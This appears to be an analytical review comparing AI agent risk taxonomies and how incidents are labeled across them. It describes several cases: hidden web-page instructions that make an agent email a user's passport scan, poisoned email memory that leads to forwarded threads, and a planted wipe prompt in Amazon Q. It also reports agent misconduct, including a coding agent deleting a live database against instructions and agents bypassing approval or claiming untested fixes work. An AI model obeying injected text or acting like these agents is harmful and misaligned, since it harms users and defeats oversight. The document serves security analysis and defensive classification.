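Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a hotel's web page. The page contains hidden instructions to find the user's passport scan and email it to an address. The agent sends the scan, then gives the user a good summary.

Under OWASP's LLM list, this incident counts as both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. It also counts as excessive agency if the agent could send attachments without approval. Each entry describes a different part of the event: how the attacker got in, what the user lost and why nothing stopped it. A company that counts incidents by entry could therefore count this one three times.

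Goal hijack, in the agentic top ten, is a close match. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. But the agent also used a legitimate email tool to do harm, which is tool misuse. OWASP's longer threats document has the same overlap. Under T6, it describes an "indirect plan injection", in which hidden instructions in a tool's output lead to a data leak. But the definition of T2, tool misuse, includes "agent hijacking", in which an agent takes in hostile data and then acts on it, and the definition of T6 cites agent hijacking too. A labeler might also reasonably add T9, identity spoofing, because one of its examples is an agent that sends malicious emails in its user's name after receiving injected instructions.

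In Microsoft's taxonomy, the failure mode is cross-domain prompt injection and the effect is agent action abuse. Bryan and colleagues define that effect as adding the attacker's purpose while keeping the agent's original one. This fits the hotel example better than "goal hijack" does, since the agent still finished the user's task. The distinction matters in practice because a monitor that checks only whether the agent completed its task would miss the leak.

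ATLAS breaks the same event into steps. The attacker uses LLM Prompt Injection to get control, Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools to collect the scan, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation to send it out. Each label records a separate step, so giving one event several labels is not a sign of confusion here. But ATLAS does have some double entries. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a comparison of security frameworks, notes that ATLAS lists malicious content in project files that makes an agent run commands under both a prompt-writing technique and the Execution tactic.

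The agent lists agree more closely on a slightly different attack, in which the page contains an instruction for the agent to remember and leak documents next week. OWASP's two agent lists, Microsoft's taxonomy and ATLAS all have a category for poisoned memory. OWASP's LLM list matches only partially, and OWASP notes that memory poisoning goes beyond the static data poisoning in that list. Bryan and colleagues tried such an attack on an email assistant by putting the instruction in an ordinary-looking message. The assistant later replied to a sender as usual, then forwarded the thread to the attacker. It handled unrelated email correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

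Removing the attacker has the opposite effect. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the passport scan to a travel agent called Maria, and it picks the wrong Maria from the address book. The loss is the same, but ATLAS has no category for it, since it catalogs what adversaries do. No entry in the agentic top ten fits well. OWASP's T7 covers agents that misinterpret goals without any malicious input, but its definition excludes behavior that is merely random error, and T5 treats hallucinations as something attackers exploit. OWASP's LLM list covers the disclosure but not the mistake that caused it. Microsoft's taxonomy does have a category that fits, "misinterpretation of instructions".

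### Accidents in security lists

Accidents account for a large part of the publicly recorded harm from AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events, including successful demonstrations by researchers as well as real damage. In 92 of them, no adversary triggered the failure. Of those, 87 caused real harm, nearly half of the registry's 184 records of real harm. These numbers are not failure rates, since nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

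Kumar and colleagues also mapped the registry's 487 records onto OWASP's agentic top ten. They judged 36 to be outside its scope and gave each of the other 451 (93%) at least one code. But the mapping rules required a code for every in-scope accident, and a record could have several, so complete coverage within the list's scope does not show that the accidents fit the categories well. There is also no measure of agreement between reviewers, because the second reviewer could see the existing labels.

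Labels can be uncertain even for a well-known incident. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. OWASP's threats document gives this as an example of a supply chain attack, although none of the causes it lists, such as poor separation between test and live systems, is a compromised component from a supplier. In the launch post for the top ten, Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the same incident under rogue agents. OWASP released the two documents together and described them as synchronized.

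The "rogue agents" label is not a clear fit either, and labelers could disagree about it depending on which summary they used. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes rogue agents as compromised agents that show misalignment or act on their own, which would exclude Replit's agent because nobody had tampered with it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes them as "compromised or misaligned", which might include it.

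Amazon Q, a coding assistant, also appears under two headings. An attacker planted a prompt in its source code telling it to wipe users' machines, and Amazon unknowingly released the altered code. The prompt did not work as intended. OWASP's threats document classifies the incident as a supply chain attack, while the launch post classifies it as tool misuse. Both are correct, because the attacker used the supply chain to try to make the agent misuse its tools. Classifying risk source and failure mode separately would resolve this disagreement, but not the one about Replit, where the category itself is in doubt.

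Broader taxonomies include more accidents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into safety, alignment, transparency, privacy and governance. Its examples include an agent that deletes files still in use because their names match "old", and one that recalls a previous user's health data in a new session. But it also lists cases where nobody can be held liable after an agent causes harm, which is a legal consequence that could follow from almost any of the other failures.

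Such gaps can also affect testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 indirect injection cases, and found that the cases cover three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces. Every case starts with an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still make mistakes when no attacker is involved, such as sending documents to someone with the same name as the intended recipient.

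### How product-neutral are they?

None of the five lists names a type of product in its categories, but many entries assume that the agent has a particular component. OWASP's threats document makes these assumptions the most explicit. It lists six questions, including whether the agent stores memories, uses tools, relies on a human or works with other agents, and attaches threats to each question. For example, T1 and T5 do not apply to an agent with no stored memory, and T12, T13 and T14 do not apply to an agent that works alone. This makes the list easier to use for a new product, because readers can see which categories do not apply and why.

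Microsoft's taxonomy depends more heavily on one design, the multi-agent system. Bryan and colleagues list six new security failures that they consider unique to agents, such as inserting a malicious agent into a group or impersonating a trusted one. They say all six are likely to occur in multi-agent systems. None of the six applies to a browser agent that works alone, which leaves only the failures in the "existing" group. That group includes indirect prompt injection, which they call potentially the most significant failure mode of all. They caution that not every failure applies to every system.

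Some risks in OWASP's agentic top ten apply only to certain kinds of products. Insecure inter-agent communication requires at least two agents. Unexpected code execution barely applies to ChatGPT Atlas, whose agent mode cannot run code in the browser, but it matters a great deal for OpenClaw, which can run any shell command. Whether cascading failures require multiple agents depends on the definition. Tenable describes an error spreading through linked agents, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of automated pipelines, which could include a single agent that feeds ordinary software.

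Some ATLAS techniques are even narrower. "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" applies only where strangers can publish tools, such as on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. "Discover AI Agent Configuration: Activation Triggers" applies only to agents that an event, such as an incoming email, can start. These entries are useless for some products, but their names make it fairly clear which products those are.

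The catalog has also had to change as products did. MITRE's October 2025 update renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so the name no longer ties the technique to plugins. A few months later, MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw onto ATLAS. The title of Sundar (2026), *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, indicates that this work found new techniques and identified the ones attackers were most likely to use. ATLAS was useful for describing a personal assistant, but it did not yet include every relevant technique.

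Examples can tie a list to certain products even when its definitions are general. The six incidents in OWASP's launch post involve office and chat assistants, coding tools and an early general-purpose agent, but no browser agent. Adding browser examples might help labelers, as civilian examples helped those in the aviation study.

### One standard or several?

People use these lists for different jobs, so we might not expect the lists to match. A red teamer rehearsing an attack needs the steps in order, which ATLAS provides. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE's partners have written playbooks that reproduce prompt injection against company chatbots. A developer with limited time gets more from ten ranked risks than from a catalog of attack techniques, and an auditor needs requirements to check. But Microsoft recommends its single taxonomy to engineers, security testers and risk managers,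 so one list can serve several groups if it contains enough detail.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes both OWASP top tens for stopping at ten risks, for limited coverage of harmful content and of a system's life cycle, and for being hard to turn into specific defenses. Cisco was presenting its own broader framework as the alternative, but the criticism has some merit. Ten entries cannot cover every risk, as the missing entry for resource exhaustion shows. But labelers may struggle to apply a hundred categories consistently, as they did with the detailed codes in HFACS.

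Separate lists can also give similar threats different names. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to systems that use MCP, found earlier studies using "name collision" and "shadowing attack" for similar ideas. It checked each candidate threat against the OWASP lists and ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of conventional cyberattacks, and gave a new identifier only to those they did not cover. This reduces duplication and shows which threats in one tool ecosystem the general lists missed.

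OWASP now publishes its own crosswalks. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU AI Act. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps the agentic top ten to AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI systems, in both directions. It identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, notably around agent identity and containing an agent while it runs. These mappings help a company find missing safeguards. They are less useful for comparing incidents, because linking a risk to a control does not show that two people would label the same incident the same way.

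A shared way of recording what happened may matter more for comparing products than a shared list. Separately from the OWASP codes, Kumar and colleagues record who or what acted, how the event became public and whether anyone was harmed. If the passport scan leak were recorded this way, a red teamer could add the ATLAS techniques and an auditor could note the missing approval step, and both would still be describing the same leak.

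## What changed when one taxonomy was carried to a personal assistant and a coding agent?

The clearest attempt to carry one taxonomy to new products comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where researchers wrote a risk taxonomy for general tool-using agents. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues adapted it to OpenClaw, the personal assistant, and Codex, the coding agent. They kept all 32 original categories and added 15 more: 11 for OpenClaw and four for Codex. Most of the 15 seem to fill gaps in the original list, and at least half of the OpenClaw additions also describe failures that Codex can have, so the higher count for OpenClaw is weak evidence that the taxonomy fit it much worse.

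### The original taxonomy

The taxonomy comes from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether a trajectory is safe. It has eight risk sources, 14 failure modes and ten harms. Of the benchmark's 1,000 trajectories, 497 are unsafe, and each of these is labeled with one risk source, one failure mode and one harm.

In one example, a user asks an agent to pay $150 to a supplier called Acme Vendor Solutions. The supplier's record lists a different company, Global Payouts Inc, as the account holder, but the agent pays anyway. The risk source is "corrupted tool feedback", because the wrong detail arrived in a tool's output. The failure mode is "failure to validate tool outputs", and the harm is financial.

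When several labels seem possible, labelers choose the earliest factor that made the run unsafe, along with the agent's main unsafe behavior and the main consequence. This keeps the counts simple, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can drop a valid second label when a failure has several causes.

Risk sources and failure modes also belong to broader families, but the ten harms do not. A risk can come from the user's input, from something the agent observes in its environment, from an external tool or from the agent's own reasoning. A failure can be something the agent does or something it writes.

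In *AgentDoG*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on the same taxonomy. They argue for separate dimensions using the example of a flat list that puts prompt injection next to unauthorized access. Prompt injection is a source of risk. Unauthorized access is harder to classify, even for them, since they treat it as a harm in their introduction and as a behavior in the next section.

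### What was allowed to change

Yang and colleagues kept the three dimensions fixed. A follow-up paper, *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2026), explains why. New products create specific risks faster than any fixed list can cover them, but a separate taxonomy for every product would leave developers with incompatible tests and training data. If the dimensions stay the same, developers can still compare results by dimension.

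The taxonomy kept its dimensions, but this is only weak evidence that it transfers, because almost any harmful run has an origin, a behavior and a result. All 14 new risk sources and failure modes fit into existing families, but this is weak evidence too, because it is hard to think of a risk that does not come from the user, the environment, a tool or the agent itself.

Within each dimension, the researchers allowed themselves two kinds of change. They could add a category when no existing one described a risk precisely, or sharpen an inherited category by keeping its name and definition and adding a note on what it meant in the new product.

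They did not remove, merge or rename anything, so "Physical and health harm" stays on the Codex list whether or not Codex ever causes any. These rules kept all 32 original categories on the list, so their presence does not show that all 32 are useful for a coding agent.

### The 15 additions

The additions are seven risk sources, seven failure modes and one harm, which bring the combined list to 47 categories. For each one, the last column below gives the original category with the closest definition.

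| New category | Added for | What it covers | Closest original category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk sources** | | | |
| Sender or session identity ambiguity | OpenClaw | The agent acts with the wrong authority because it is unclear who sent an instruction | None |
| Persistent memory or session-state contamination | OpenClaw | Poisoned or outdated memory, history or cookies distort later decisions | Indirect prompt injection; unreliable information |
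| Skill or plugin supply-chain compromise | OpenClaw | An attacker poisons a skill, plugin, dependency or update | Malicious tool execution |
| Platform or tool vulnerability exploitation | OpenClaw | Something triggers a known software flaw during the run | Malicious tool execution |
| Policy precedence misinterpretation | OpenClaw, with a note for Codex | The agent ranks the user's wishes, system policy and approval rules in the wrong order | Inherent agent failures |
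| Repository artifact injection | Codex | A README file, bug report or code comment contains misleading instructions | Indirect prompt injection |
| Dependency or MCP supply-chain compromise | Codex | An attacker poisons a package, installer, MCP server or update | Malicious tool execution |
| **Failure modes** | | | |
| Approval bypass or missing human-in-the-loop | OpenClaw | An action that needs review runs without it, or the wrong person approves it | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
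| Action scope overreach | OpenClaw, with a note for Codex | The agent does more than the user asked | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Cross-tool attack chaining | OpenClaw, with a note for Codex | Tool calls that are harmless alone combine into a harmful sequence | None |
| Cross-channel or recipient misrouting | OpenClaw | A message or file goes to the wrong person or chat | Incorrect tool parameters |
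| Unsafe unattended automation | OpenClaw, with a note for Codex | Scheduled jobs keep taking risky actions with nobody watching | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Destructive workspace mutation | Codex | Edits or deletions go beyond the coding task | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Unsafe shell or script execution | Codex | The agent runs unsafe or untrusted commands, scripts or installers | Insecure interaction or execution |
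| **Harm** | | | |
| Compliance, legal and auditability harm | OpenClaw, with a note for Codex | The run breaks rules on approval, data handling or record-keeping | None |

Twelve of the 15 closely resemble an entry in the original list. The original taxonomy could probably have covered most of these cases, though less precisely. The extra precision can be useful. For example, a private reply sent to the wrong chat and a payment with a mistyped amount both contain an incorrect tool parameter, but they need different safeguards.

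The harm dimension changed least, perhaps because losing money or privacy is much the same whichever product causes it. Its one addition, compliance harm, differs from the other harms because Yang and colleagues define it by the breach of a rule, even when the immediate damage is limited. An assistant that runs a command without the required approval could have "policy precedence misinterpretation" as its risk source, "approval bypass" as its failure mode and "compliance harm" as its harm. All three labels would describe little more than the missing approval.

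### Sharpened categories

The published tables put four kinds of improper tool use in one row, so the 32 original categories occupy 29 rows. Yang and colleagues added Codex notes to 22 rows, including every risk source. Only four of those 22, all harms, also have OpenClaw notes. The remaining seven rows have no note for either product. Two of them concern harmful text, and five are broad harms, such as psychological harm and unfair treatment.

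| Inherited category | Original meaning | Codex note |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tool feedback | Someone has tampered with a tool's output | Build, test or code-analysis output is manipulated, partial or misleading |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's own prompt contains hidden instructions | The user pastes a bug report or ticket into the request |
| Unauthorized information disclosure | The agent reveals private information | The information may be a password or key stored with the code |
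| Inefficient or wasteful execution | The agent finishes the task but wastes time or money | The agent repeatedly rebuilds the whole project |
| Inaccurate, misleading or unverified information | The agent states something false | The agent says a fix works without enough testing |

Most of the notes are examples from the new setting. They may help labelers, as civilian examples did with HFACS, but nobody has compared labeling with and without them.

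A few notes also shift a category's boundary. The original definition of corrupted tool feedback requires a compromised or manipulated output. The Codex note also includes partial output, which can happen without an attacker, for example when a test log is cut short. The Codex note for "unreliable or misinformation" includes misleading diagnostics, so the same incomplete log could now fit either category.

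Prompt injection has also become harder to divide into categories. Suppose an attacker writes malicious instructions in a comment on a bug report. If the user pastes the comment into a request, the risk source is direct prompt injection. If Codex finds the comment in the repository's issue thread, it is repository artifact injection. If Codex finds it on what the notes call a "repository-adjacent" discussion page, it is indirect prompt injection. Pasted text differs from the other two because it arrives as part of the user's request. The difference between an issue thread and an adjacent discussion page seems much less important, and a defense that works for one would probably work for the other.

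In one case, the researchers sharpened an old category and added a new one for almost the same behavior. The Codex note for "insecure interaction or execution" mentions untrusted repository scripts, downloaded installers and shell commands that break the runtime's policy. The new category "unsafe shell or script execution" covers all three. Yang and colleagues give no rule for choosing between the two categories.

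### Differences between runtimes, or gaps in the list?

Five of the 11 OpenClaw categories carry a note that a similar pattern occurs in Codex. Such overlap should be rare if the additions reflect real differences between the products. The note for action scope overreach calls the pattern "central in Codex", where an agent may edit files that the user never mentioned. The summary of the Codex adaptation also lists compliance harm as an inherited category, although it is not one of the original ten harms.

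The OpenClaw and Codex supply-chain categories look like one idea applied to different components. Both definitions cover a poisoned dependency or update channel. OpenClaw's also includes skills and plugins, while Codex's includes installers and MCP servers. A hostile package fits both definitions, and since OpenClaw can run Codex sessions, it could reach both products in one run.

Codex has no separate note for approval bypass, but two of its other notes cover the same failure. The note for "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" describes crossing a boundary without approval, and the note for "procedural deviation" describes skipping an approval checkpoint. A team that counted labels would find approval bypass in OpenClaw and none in Codex, even if both agents ignored the same kind of rule.

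Yang and colleagues also list the actions they consider sensitive in each product, with eight types for each. Seven of the eight match closely:

| OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|
| External send | External code or data transfer |
| Destructive write | Destructive workspace mutation |
| Privilege change | Privilege or sandbox boundary expansion |
| Secrets access | Secret access |
| Code execution | Execution of untrusted scripts |
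| Cross-boundary network calls | Network-boundary crossing |
| Unattended automation | Unattended coding automation |
| High-cost operations | No close match |
| No close match | Unsafe dependency installation |

The lists are only representative, but they suggest that several of the new categories are not specific to one product. OpenClaw's sensitive actions include destructive writes and code execution, yet the taxonomy treats destructive edits and unsafe shell commands as specific to Codex. Both lists include unattended automation, but the taxonomy assigns the corresponding category to OpenClaw alone.

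Other general taxonomies, from OWASP and Microsoft, already covered memory poisoning and compromised tools or suppliers. The original ATBench taxonomy had no separate category for memory, and it covered malicious tools but not the supply chain that delivers them. Applying the taxonomy to OpenClaw made these gaps easier to see, but they would also have affected many general tool-using agents.

As published, the two sets of additions share no categories. If the five OpenClaw categories with Codex notes count as shared, and the two supply-chain categories count as one, six of the 14 distinct additions are shared. This would raise the Jaccard overlap among the additions from 0 to 6/14, or 0.43. Counting approval bypass as shared too would raise it to 0.50.

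Some differences remain. Identity ambiguity and misrouted messages matter in OpenClaw because several people may write to it through several chat channels, while repository artifact injection requires an agent that works with a repository. But even these risks depend on what the agent can do, not on which product it is. A coding agent that took requests from a team's group chat could also confuse two senders, and OpenClaw could read a hostile README while working on software. Attaching such categories to capabilities, as OWASP's threats document does, would be more accurate.

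The totals of 11 and four also reflect how the researchers chose to adapt the list. They mostly wrote notes for Codex and new categories for OpenClaw, though some of those categories could have been notes. For example, a note under "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" could have covered scheduled jobs that run with nobody watching. These two methods would have produced different totals even if both products had departed equally from the original list.

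It is also unclear how badly the original list failed before it was changed. Yang and colleagues cite documentation from OpenClaw and OpenAI to describe the two products, but they do not report sorting existing cases into the 32 original categories and counting those that did not fit. The first adaptation of HFACS to rail yards had the same problem, since the changes came before any test.

### Permissions and missing safeguards

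Two rules keep a product's settings out of the labels. Yang and colleagues treat excessive permissions, disabled safeguards and the lack of a way to undo an action as background conditions, not as risk sources, failure modes or harms. A software vulnerability counts as a risk source only if the trajectory shows that something exploited it.

The researchers recommend recording the background conditions separately, in fields such as the agent's permissions, the state of its safeguards, whether the action required approval and whether anyone could reverse it.

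This separation should help the taxonomy transfer. Suppose OpenClaw, with full access to its owner's computer, misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder, and Codex makes the same mistake inside its sandbox. Both mistakes get the same failure mode, and the difference in access goes in another field. The separation also keeps nearly every OpenClaw command from counting as a failure just because of the default settings.

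However, the labels alone don't record whether an agent had too much access, a common cause of serious damage. Microsoft's taxonomy has a category for incorrect permissions, and OWASP's LLM list has one for excessive agency, but neither would match an ATBench label in a crosswalk that left out the background fields. Because those fields are only recommended, a company could follow the labeling rules and still have no record that its worst failures all involved agents with unlimited access.

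"Approval bypass or missing human-in-the-loop" is also hard to reconcile with the first rule. It applies when an action that should go to review runs directly, but the definition doesn't specify who decides which actions need review. If the owner's settings determine this, an OpenClaw assistant with default settings can run any command on its host machine without bypassing anything. If the labeler decides, a missing safeguard counts as a failure mode despite the first rule. Two careful labelers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same command.

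### Can results from the two products be compared?

According to Yang and colleagues, the benchmarks for OpenClaw and Codex remain comparable because they use the same task, three dimensions and program for generating trajectories. A model can judge a trajectory from any product as safe or unsafe, but comparing individual categories across products is riskier.

For example, a malicious README might count as indirect prompt injection in the original benchmark and repository artifact injection in the Codex version. Codex would then have a lower count for indirect injection even if the attacks were the same. Adding up the categories within a family avoids this problem, since both labels belong to the environmental observation family. But that family also includes mistakes caused by outdated information, so the total is a poor measure of attacks.

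The proportion of each category doesn't measure how common that risk is in real use, because the developers control the mix. The program picks categories from the taxonomy, and *AgentDoG 1.5* describes extra steps to stop frequent patterns from dominating the training data.

The benchmarks also differ in their share of unsafe cases. Each has 500 trajectories, but 296 are unsafe for OpenClaw and 250 for Codex, so a detector that always answered "unsafe" would score 59% on OpenClaw and 50% on Codex. If the unsafe cases were spread evenly, each failure mode would have only about 16 trajectories in either benchmark. The records also have different formats, so the lower scores most detectors had on Codex do not necessarily mean that its failures are harder to recognize.

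A fairer comparison would give both products the same tasks. *WildClawBench* runs the same 60 tasks under OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and a fourth agent, and grades them all the same way. It measures what agents can do, not how safe they are, but a safety version could put the same trap in each task, use the same model throughout, and show whether the runtime changes how the agent fails.

### Why generated cases cannot reveal a missing category

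The larger problem is circularity. To create a trajectory, the program picks one risk source, one failure mode and one harm from the taxonomy. A language model plans a task that connects them, and other models write the user's request, the tool calls and the results. In an unsafe trajectory, the agent's mistake is part of the plan. Every planned case has a category before the models write it, so the taxonomy covers 100% of planned cases by design.

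Quality checks make an unexpected category even less likely to appear, because they reject trajectories in which the agent's behavior does not match the planned labels. When the developers built the larger training set for *AgentDoG*, their checks kept about 52% of the generated trajectories. The rest failed for several reasons, including broken formatting, and the developers do not say how many had mismatched labels. Some of the mismatched trajectories might have contained a type of failure that nobody had planned, so they would be worth reading to find gaps in the taxonomy.

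After these checks, five members of the research team read all 1,000 trajectories in the original benchmark and corrected 165 labels, affecting about a quarter of the unsafe cases. The planned label was therefore often wrong. But the reviewers looked for a better label within the taxonomy, and Li and colleagues do not report how many cases, if any, fit none of its categories. Yang and colleagues do not describe a similar review for OpenClaw or Codex.

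The best reply to this objection is an experiment on real records. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 generated trajectories, then tested it on R-Judge, a benchmark built from records of real agent interactions. Its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe runs rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, so the generated cases must have something in common with real ones. But the model only had to label each run safe or unsafe, so it would have received credit for flagging a real failure even if that failure fit no ATBench category. The experiment also used the original taxonomy, without the additions for OpenClaw and Codex.

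Three graduate students rated a sample of the trajectories 4.09 out of 5 for realism on average, but Li and colleagues warn against assuming that the benchmark's trajectories have the same distribution as those of agents in use.

### What real logs would add

Logs from real use would contain failures that nobody chose in advance. A team could collect unsafe OpenClaw and Codex runs from such logs and sort them into the 32 original categories before looking at the 15 additions. The share that fit would provide the missing figure for how much the original categories cover.

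The leftover cases would help distinguish the two explanations. If misrouted messages appeared only in OpenClaw logs, that would support a real difference between the runtimes, provided some Codex agents could send messages too. If cross-tool attack chains appeared in both sets of logs and labelers could not place them, the original list had a gap. Real logs would also show which inherited categories never occur in a coding agent and how often a failure has two equally important causes.

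Such a study would be difficult because the logs would contain private messages and passwords, and serious failures may be rare. Some failures would also be hard to spot, such as a memory file that slowly fills with false information.

Browser agents would need a study of their own, because none of the three ATBench benchmarks covers them. A browser version of the taxonomy might need few new categories, because the original definitions already mention web pages, screenshots, phishing links and deceptive buttons, and two of the OpenClaw additions mention cookies and flaws in browser control. But *AgentDoG 1.5* works mainly with text records and leaves graphical interfaces to future work. If a misleading image caused an agent to click the wrong button, a text record might show the click but not its cause, and a labeler could easily blame the agent's own reasoning.

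## Do categories fixed on some systems hold on others?

ATBench generated its cases from its own categories, so it could not reveal a missing category. A few teams that study why agents fail at their tasks have run a fairer test, applying a finished taxonomy to failures that other people collected from other systems. Their broad categories usually fit the new cases, but the frequency of each category varies greatly between systems. It is much less certain that people outside the original team would apply the labels the same way.

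### Nine root causes, frozen before the test

The clearest test comes from Microsoft Research's *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which sorted failed runs by root cause, starting with 125 trajectories from three very different settings. τ-bench tests a single agent that handles retail orders for a simulated customer. Flash is a multi-agent system that follows a troubleshooting guide to diagnose incidents in production cloud services. Magentic-One is a general-purpose system in which an orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, read files and run code.

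Three annotators read trajectories from these settings without a list of categories. They noted every failure and marked as critical the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. They merged their notes into categories until new trajectories stopped producing new kinds of failure, and then froze the definitions. As a test, the team labeled 45 further trajectories, five from each of nine task domains, using only the frozen definitions. Seven of the domains came from MAST, a collection and taxonomy of multi-agent failures, and two from the Who&When dataset.

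Barke and colleagues classify each trajectory by its critical failure alone. In one run, a browsing agent could not download a paper, and the orchestrator recovered by handing the job to a file-reading agent, which then tried to open a file that did not exist. Barke and colleagues classify the run as "invention of new information" because of the made-up file path, while the Who&When labelers had blamed the earlier download problem. The two teams could agree on what happened and still report different causes because they had different rules for choosing which failure to label.

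The table shows the share of trajectories in each set with each root cause.

| Root cause | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departed from the instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invented, altered or omitted information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Misread tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
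| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Lacked information needed for the task | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Hit a safety rule or access restriction | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Could not reach a tool or service | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Number of trajectories | 39 | 42 | 44 | 45 |

Misread tool output is common in every column, from 20.5% to 34.1%. With only about 40 trajectories in each set, chance could account for that spread. Departures from the instructions or plan are also common in every column. Nearly every agent has instructions to follow and tool results to read, so these two categories plausibly apply widely.

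Under-specified requests, where the agent lacked information it needed, account for 33.3% of failures in τ-bench and none in Magentic-One or the held-out set. The difference between 13 of 39 cases in one set and none of 44 in another is unlikely to be due to chance. The likelier reason is that a retail customer reveals details over a conversation, so the agent can fail by not asking for them. Access restrictions show the reverse pattern and account for a fifth of Magentic-One's failures, probably because it browses the open web, where it encounters logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs. Test priorities based on one of these agents would therefore suit the other poorly.

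Even the most widespread category, "misread tool output", may be widespread partly because it is defined broadly. It includes cases where the agent used only part of a result or misread a report from another agent. Misread output is also not a leading cause of failure in every collection. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed trajectories into a finer taxonomy, in which "tool/evidence output misread" is among the rarest labels. That study is about communication between agents, so its systems may depend less on tools, or its label may be narrower.

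### How much the held-out set can show

The published percentages for the held-out set add up to 44 of its 45 trajectories. The remaining one may have fit no category, or the table may contain an error. Coverage is high either way, but the sample is small. Even if all 45 trajectories fit and were independent, the true share of trajectories that fit no category could be as high as about 7%.

Three categories account for 38 of the 44 labeled trajectories, four others account for the remaining six, and two never occur. The test therefore provides fair support for the three common categories but little evidence about the rest. One of the rare categories, the invalid tool call, never appeared as a critical failure in the three original settings. It was presumably on the list because the annotators had also recorded failures from which agents recovered. It appeared once in the held-out set, which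 is a small reason to record every failure when building a taxonomy.

Ten of the 45 new trajectories came from Who&When, which had already supplied all the Magentic-One trajectories. MAST's collection also includes Magentic-One runs, so some of the other 35 may come from that system.

Three annotators independently labeled 30 trajectories from τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One, and the taxonomy's reported kappa of 0.89 is the average for the three pairs of annotators. The team then reviewed the disagreements to refine the definitions. This kappa is good evidence of agreement on the systems that shaped the categories. Barke and colleagues give no human agreement figure for the held-out set, which therefore tests coverage more than agreement.

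The nine categories also describe ordinary task failures, and none covers attacks. If an agent obeyed a malicious web page and never finished its task, a labeler would probably have to call that a departure from the plan. If the agent obeyed the page but still finished the task, the run might not count as a failure. A safety rule that stops an agent is one of the nine causes of failure, although a security team might count the same event as a success. The good fit on new systems is therefore weak evidence about whether categories such as indirect prompt injection would hold there too.

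### Agreement on new multi-agent systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) measures agreement on systems that were not used to build its taxonomy, MAST. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes, derived from 150 trajectories in five multi-agent frameworks and grouped into flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or poor checks on the result. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after three rounds of discussion on 15 trajectories.

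The team then applied the unchanged taxonomy to two new systems and two new benchmarks. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79, so the definitions evidently made sense for the new systems. The drop from 0.88 could reflect less familiar systems, a different mix of failures or a different sample. Kappa measures agreement between annotators, so neither figure shows whether the taxonomy covers all the failures that occur.

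The mix of failures differed markedly between systems, as it did with AgentRx. Cemri and colleagues left out closed products such as Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, because they had no trajectories for those products. Researchers could therefore inspect all the new systems.

### Coverage depends on where the cases come from

Two other teams compared their own categories with MAST and got very different results. Barke and colleagues ran an automatic labeler on 1,022 of MAST's own trajectories, and 7.6% received a label with no MAST counterpart, such as an invalid tool call or an unreachable service. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, studied 1,196 failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% belonged to types with no MAST counterpart.

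One reason for the gap is that a public bug report can concern anything that stops the software working. The most common type on GitHub, at 26.3%, was a failure in an outside tool or service, and outside conditions of all kinds were the main cause of 47.5% of the failures. MAST could reasonably exclude these, since a broken payment service is not a failure of cooperation between agents. But even if MAST covered none of the outside failures, at least another 15.5% of all the GitHub failures involved the agent's own behavior and had no counterpart in MAST.

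The results also depend on how the taxonomies are compared. Li, Bahsoon and Chen use 65 types, while Barke's team uses only nine, and narrow types are more likely to lack a match. To check their mapping, Li, Bahsoon and Chen also inspected 50 randomly chosen failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. The type-by-type mapping put that number at 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures. Mapping one taxonomy's types to another's can therefore misstate how well individual failures would fit.

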